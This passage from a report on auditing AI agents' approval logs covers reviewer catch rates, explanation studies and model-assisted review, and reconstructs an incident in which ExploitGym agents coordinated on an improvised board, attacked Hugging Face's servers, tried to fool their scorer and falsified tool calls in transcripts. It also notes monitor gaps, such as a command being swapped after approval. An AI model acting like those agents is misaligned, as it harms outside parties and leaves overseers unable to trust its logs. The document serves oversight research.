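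The auditor should also expect a sample of 300 to be clean, since it would miss all 17 wrong approvals about 95% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including even one, the auditor would have to read about 16,000 approvals, which would take nearly seven 40-hour weeks at a minute each.

Reviewers can instead read more of the records where a mistake is likely or would do serious harm. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource, and contrasts a person facing a 300th routine approval with one who has been asked only five times and reads each request carefully. Shi and DiFranzo suggest concentrating human attention on actions that are hard to reverse, are very uncertain, or affect people other than the user. Their criteria are meant for checks before an action, but they also work for choosing which records to read afterwards.

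Imagine that 2,000 of the approvals were for irreversible actions, and that these include 12 of the 17 wrong ones. The auditor has time to read 1,000 records:

| How the auditor spends the time | Wrong approvals expected in the sample |
|---|---|
| 1,000 from all approvals | 0.17 |
| 800 irreversible, 200 others | 4.8 |

To estimate the total number of faults from the second sample, the auditor has to weight each fault by the number of actions it represents. The auditor read 800 of the 2,000 irreversible actions, so each fault found there counts as 2.5. A fault among the 200 sampled low-risk actions would count as about 488. If those 200 are clean, the rule gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the fault rate, so there could still be more than 1,400 wrong approvals in the low-risk group. The auditor therefore can't call that group safe and should keep sampling it.

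The risk rating shouldn't come from the reviewer alone, because the mistake that led it to approve an action may also lead it to rate that action as low risk. A simple program can identify deletions and force-pushes from the commands themselves. Where the typed steps exist, approvals deserve extra attention if a block rule matched but the reviewer decided that the user had consented, because misread consent caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined.

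All of this assumes that readers recognise the faults they see. If they catch only a share d of those faults and find none in a sample of n records, the upper bound on the fault rate is 3/(d × n).

### How often people catch a dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people review an agent's actions. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

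The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of cases where only one of them caught the danger, from which the rest follow:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

If people and the reviewer had both checked each command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the reviewer alone. If their mistakes were unrelated, people should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed. They caught six, so those commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

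People caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level. Fatigue is the natural explanation for the drop, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when the dangerous command would appear.

The study has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, in a test environment where none of the testers' own code was at risk. Anthropic gives no figures for how often either side refused harmless commands in the study, and a reviewer can catch more dangerous commands by refusing more of everything. The study also didn't test whether showing people reasons would help. The gap is so large that these limits probably don't reverse the result for quick approvals of this kind, but the study doesn't cover an auditor who has time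 to read a full record.

The pattern is similar in real use. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, though most of those prompts are probably harmless. They reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, perhaps because they read plans more carefully or because plans more often need changing. Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is the better solution, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

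A prompt may also give people too little to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run.

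### Whether reasons help people find mistakes

A justification record would give the reader more information than a bare command. The extra information is less certain to improve the reader's judgments, because reasons can either help the reader find an error or persuade the reader that there isn't one. Most of the experiments concern answers to questions, so they apply only indirectly to records of verdicts.

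The result most favorable to showing people reasons comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right and answered correctly 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With an explanation written by a language model, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. The percentages imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people who saw only its answers did worse than if they had accepted every one, and people who also saw explanations did better than that.

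*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave its sources or when its explanation was inconsistent.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of reasons in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave groups of 25 high school graduates eight hard entrance-exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry, each with an AI's answer, and asked them to judge whether the answers were correct. Half of the AI's answers were wrong.

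| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, the model's reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning makes people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. The evidence for their same conclusion about one-sided reasons is slightly stronger, and reasons on both sides gave the best results. But each figure for wrong answers comes from only about 100 judgments, so gaps of four or seven points could easily be due to chance.

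People's opinions of the reasons didn't reliably reflect their value. People rated the one-sided reasons helpful 83% of the time for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the model's own reasoning, even though a different model had written the one-sided reasons afterwards. Someone reading a log could be just as satisfied with a well-written reason that played no part in the verdict.

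The layout of the reasons also affects how well people review them. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in worked solutions and showed them to 50 people in six formats. With plain step-by-step text, people located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of correct solutions. With the most popular format, which gave a plan before carrying it out, they located 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2%.

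This is a warning for anyone designing typed steps, since readers can like a tidy structure that doesn't help them. But it isn't strong evidence against such steps, because each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so a few people could account for some of the differences. Also, unlike the force-push table, the planned format didn't pair each step with something to check it against.

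Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, came closer to real log review by asking people to check the finished work of a web-browsing agent. In a trial of different summary formats, people caught 39% of wrong results when they saw a flowchart of the agent's actions, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the comparison is rough. People who wrongly accepted a result often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

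They then built the list of requirements into a full interface and compared it with the ordinary log, using 12 new participants. Effect sizes here are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large:

| | Ordinary log | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Seconds taken when correctly rejecting a result | 271 | 230 | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
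| Confidence when wrongly accepting a result, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The new interface made little or no difference to accuracy, but people became more confident in their mistakes. One likely cause is that the list repeated the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick beside that requirement. A justification record has the same weakness if the acting agent supplies the grounds and nobody checks them.

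A possible explanation for these results is that reasons help mainly when readers can check them. An LSAT question contains everything needed to check an explanation, while checking an agent's claim may mean going through pages of screenshots. None of the experiments tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a record should link each reason to its evidence and include the best argument against the verdict. Links alone may not be enough, because *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people inspect the evidence behind an AI's answer.

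The auditor should also reach a verdict before seeing the recorded one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

### Measuring the readers

Readers' confidence can't replace measuring how much they miss. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills checked code written by an agent, some of which had a defect that passed the automatic checks. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time was a better sign, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't.

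If an auditor's staff caught faults at the same rate and found none in 300 records, the auditor could conclude only that the fault rate is below about 2.6%, not below 1%. A company can measure how often its own reviewers catch faults by planting records with known faults, as long as it marks them so that nobody later mistakes them for real events.

Planted faults might also keep readers alert. People resolved a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The samples are small, but the effect of seeing a single failure seems to wear off quickly.

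### Using a model to read the log

A model can read far more records than a person. OpenAI uses one to investigate security alerts about Codex. When security software on an employee's computer reports something unusual, a triage agent reads the user's original request, the tool calls and their results, the approval decisions and any network blocks. It passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the event was expected behaviour, a harmless mistake or something that needs escalating.

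The alert comes from software separate from Codex's reviewer, so an action can be investigated even if the reviewer approved it. But an ordinary-looking deletion may never raise an alert. OpenAI gives no error rates for the triage agent, so nobody outside the company can tell how often it dismisses a real problem.

A company could have a model reread every approval instead of waiting for alerts. Suppose the model catches 90% of the wrong approvals in the earlier example and wrongly flags 0.4% of the correct ones. It would flag about 15 wrong approvals and 398 correct ones. A person reading those 413 records would find an error in about one of every 27, compared with one in 5,900 without the model.

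This works only if the model reading the log makes different mistakes from the reviewer. If 12 of the 17 wrong approvals came from treating a vague request as consent, and the model interpreted such requests the same way, it would catch only four or five of the 17. Its list would still contain about 400 records, so the auditor couldn't tell from its length that most of the serious errors were missing.

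A company can reduce the overlap in mistakes by using a model from a different developer and hiding the original verdict and rationale from it. The company can also give the model evidence that the reviewer never had, such as the results of tool calls, though hostile instructions in those results could mislead the model. These measures don't guarantee that the mistakes will be independent, so people should still read a random sample of the approvals that the model passed. The planted faults should also include vague requests that look like consent.

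People who read the model's analysis can adopt its mistakes. If OpenAI's security staff always read the triage agent's conclusion first, they may tend to agree with it. For some alerts, they could judge the raw log before opening the analysis, then compare their judgment with the agent's.

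## Reconstructing an incident from the records

In July 2026, OpenAI had to investigate an incident that left far more records than anyone could read. The company was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether an AI agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised on one of OpenAI's internal servers. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

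There is strong evidence of what the agents did and nearly as strong evidence that nobody had authorised it, but much weaker evidence of why they did it.

### Who held which records

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. OpenAI invited them to study the agents' behaviour and published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as theirs.

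| Investigator | Records | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Logs from its own servers, from which its staff reconstructed about 17,600 actions | Its servers couldn't log the agents' instructions or reasoning |
| OpenAI | Security alerts, server logs, the message board, and transcripts of the tests and of earlier training | It was investigating itself |
| METR and Redwood Research | 1.2 million entries from the board (agents split files into many pieces), about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | OpenAI agreed the questions, set the dates, supplied the data and could redact the report |

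OpenAI first gave the outside investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, the investigators tried to trace messages from the board to the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack, though OpenAI later traced six. OpenAI then supplied a larger set, chosen by a simple search for test runs that mentioned the board.

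The investigators repeated the check with 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 of them, the likely author but not the action for six, and neither for one. They concluded that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Without the board to compare against, nobody outside OpenAI could have known how incomplete the first set of records was.

Even in the larger set, some transcripts ended early, and others had lost stretches when the agent's working environment reset. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. In tests, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

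The investigators had six days at OpenAI, and many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them. Other copies of the model then followed up the most striking results, and people read a small selection. The work used roughly $400,000 of credits, which OpenAI provided free.

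Wijk and colleagues count this delegation among the main weaknesses of their work. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. For example, it described one agent's disguised, malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent was being deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, so it may have shared some of the attackers' blind spots. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out.

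The review didn't cover OpenAI's response to the incident or the causes in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to trace such behaviour back to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months.

### From the first alert to the source

OpenAI's technical report gives enough dates to see where the time went.

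| Date | What the records showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Suspicious network scanning, traced to an ExploitGym test that was using an internal server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Somebody had gained administrator control of the same server | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
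| 19 July | Unusual activity involving the server, again traced to ExploitGym | OpenAI began stopping the tests, without yet suspecting a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and found the link |

The intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source about nine days after the intrusion began and 23 days after the June alert. The discovery was partly luck. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face had also come across the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

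Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, which are two different faults. In June, people read the alert, found the message board and decided to let the test continue. The leaders responsible for incident response in early July didn't know about the board or understand its importance. After testing resumed, the agents wrote out their plans in transcripts, but OpenAI's monitoring of chains of thought had focused mainly on coding agents used by its staff. The delay therefore came mostly from poor judgment and unread records, rather than from missing records.

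OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed cheating so openly. But OpenAI made the estimate knowing what had happened, and the June alert shows that notifying someone may not be enough.

Two additional records would probably have helped, though this is analysis and not a finding of either report. The first is a justification record for the June decision. OpenAI's published account includes the verdict that stopping the test wasn't required, but not the standard or the grounds for it. The July responders could have learned about the message board from an entry filed under "ExploitGym" before testing resumed.

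The second is a log of every outside address that each test contacted, stored where the agents can't reach it. On 17 July, OpenAI could then have checked whether any of its tests had contacted Hugging Face, as well as whether OpenAI itself was a victim. The search would have missed some traffic that went through other companies' services, but one unexplained connection would have been enough reason to investigate. This might have saved three days, though it would have been too late to prevent the breach.

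The cause of a delay is much harder to identify when only its start and end dates are known. A portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June 2026, and the government received notice 84 days later, on 10 September. The access may not have been logged, nobody may have read the log, or someone may have read it and decided that the access didn't need reporting.

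By the same kind of analysis, the portal's own access log would show whether a record existed in June. To establish whether anyone read it, investigators would need three more dates from whoever was responsible for monitoring the access: when a person or program first flagged the access, when somebody first judged it, and when somebody decided to notify the government. If the first judgment also dates from June, the most useful missing field is the reason for that judgment.

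### What the agents did

The main facts of the Hugging Face intrusion rest on server records rather than the agents' own description of events. Hugging Face and OpenAI each recorded activity on their own servers, and their records matched on the credentials, the server name and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

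The two August reports still differ on some details, such as how many exposed Hugging Face credentials an agent found and shared on the board. OpenAI counts 14, while the outside investigators mention two.

More seriously, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified at least some tool calls in 96 transcripts, or about 7%, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the examples they found were small, obvious experiments, but they acknowledge that subtler ones would have been harder to spot.

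OpenAI, however, writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. It may be describing other runs, since the passage also discusses training. For the incident itself, the outside investigators' finding is more convincing because they give specific examples from the transcripts OpenAI supplied.

### Whether anyone had authorised it

Under the test instructions, each agent was to attack its assigned target using one specified flaw. Hugging Face's systems were not the target, and the company had not agreed to the attack. A reviewer can find the attack unjustified from the instructions and a list of the systems the agents entered, whatever the motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

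The chains of thought show that at least some agents knew their actions were unauthorised. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found strong evidence that agents often recognised their behaviour as unintended. They found no agent in these samples that concluded the attack was part of its task. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

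The agents also gave or refused each other permission. In one case, an agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person into granting access), and the first agent complied. Like a justification record, the exchange contains a request, a reason, a verdict and a judge, but the judge had no authority from OpenAI and was probably taking part in the attack itself.

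By 13 July, some agents were signing their messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. Nineteen published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. One agent seems to have acted on a signed instruction without properly checking the signature. Even a valid signature would only have proved who gave the permission. It could not have authorised an attack on Hugging Face, because no agent had the power to authorise one. The authorisation field therefore has to trace a permission back to someone with the power to grant it, as in the audit logic of Cederquist and colleagues.

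In this report's analysis, a machine-readable list of the systems permitted for each test would have been the quickest way to establish what was authorised. A program could have compared the list with the log of outside addresses and flagged Hugging Face without interpreting any agent's reasoning.

### Why they did it

To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that served as proof of a successful attack. Many tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents soon worked out how to produce flags without solving the tasks, but they mistakenly believed that OpenAI's automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. This belief appears in the agents' messages and chains of thought, but no server log could have revealed it.

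Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", rather than by stealing answers. They had analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and tag every reason each one expressed:

| Reason expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
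| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Since most agents expressed both of the top two reasons, these counts can't establish which mattered more. The conclusion depends more on a second classification, which picked one main motive for each agent. About 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or other agents' attempts. Reclassifying 15 agents would make the two groups equal. The investigators didn't have time to inspect the classifications carefully, and they believe the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

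Other evidence supports their conclusion. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for legitimate solutions. From 10 July until the attack took over, most messages on the board were about ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% that no model had ever solved. That figure doesn't depend on the agents' stated reasons, but it fits either motive, because an agent with an impossible task might look for an answer or for a way to cheat.

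OpenAI's report says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation in July and quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's logs may support his point about damage, but they would look much the same whether an agent opened a dataset to find an answer or to learn about the scorer.

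The two accounts may partly describe different agents. The search for Hugging Face credentials began when the agent that had founded the board noticed a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at similar tasks. The sample of 100 covers agents that joined two days later, when many others were already involved.

This reconstruction relies heavily on the agents' stated reasons, which may not be the real ones. Those reasons are somewhat more credible because the agents were open about cheating and a search found no attempts to manipulate their chains of thought. But some agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and one gave "peers doing it" as part of its reason for continuing. Training may also explain more of their behaviour than any motive they stated. OpenAI found that the main model had sometimes earned rewards for probing systems outside its task, and that this behaviour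 increased during one of its training runs.

Neither report proposes it, but an experiment could test the conclusion about the scorer. OpenAI could run the same tasks in a sealed simulation and truthfully tell half the agents that only the flag counts and that no scorer will read their transcripts. If the attack was mainly about the scorer, far fewer agents in that half should join a simulated attack. The test would require the original model and its full inputs. The outside investigators couldn't query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a reasonable precaution, but it left them to infer the motive from the transcripts.

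### Actions with no entry

OpenAI ran these tests without Auto-review, so there were no entries from it for any action. Even with Auto-review on, justification records might have been useless here, because an agent that goes around its reviewer doesn't leave an entry. The other agents didn't alert a person either. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it.

The objection is correct for the agent's own log, so finding a missing entry requires comparing that log with a second account. Checking the board against the transcripts was one such comparison, and it shows what could go wrong.

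The second record has to be kept where the agents can't access it. Agents had administrator access to the message board's server by 13 July, a week before OpenAI copied the board's contents. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages significantly, but they can't rule it out.

Ordinary losses also have to be rare, because someone has to find out whether an agent caused each gap in the records. Seven of the 100 sampled messages had no matching action, mostly because of resets and transcripts that ended early. At that rate, about 4,400 of the roughly 63,000 messages that weren't files would have no match, far too many to investigate individually.

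The comparison must also cover routine actions. The agents could post to the board using only the permissions they needed to install software, so a system that required verdicts only for unusual privileges would have missed the posts. A simple check on the server's contents might have caught them. The investigators sampled the non-message entries in that part of the server and judged that fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use.

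A stricter design, such as He and Yu's temporary credentials, blocks any action that lacks an approval. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But if an agent replaced a command after the reviewer approved it, the log would contain a complete and favourable entry for a command that never ran. To catch this, the company would have to compare the approved command with an independent record of what the machine executed.
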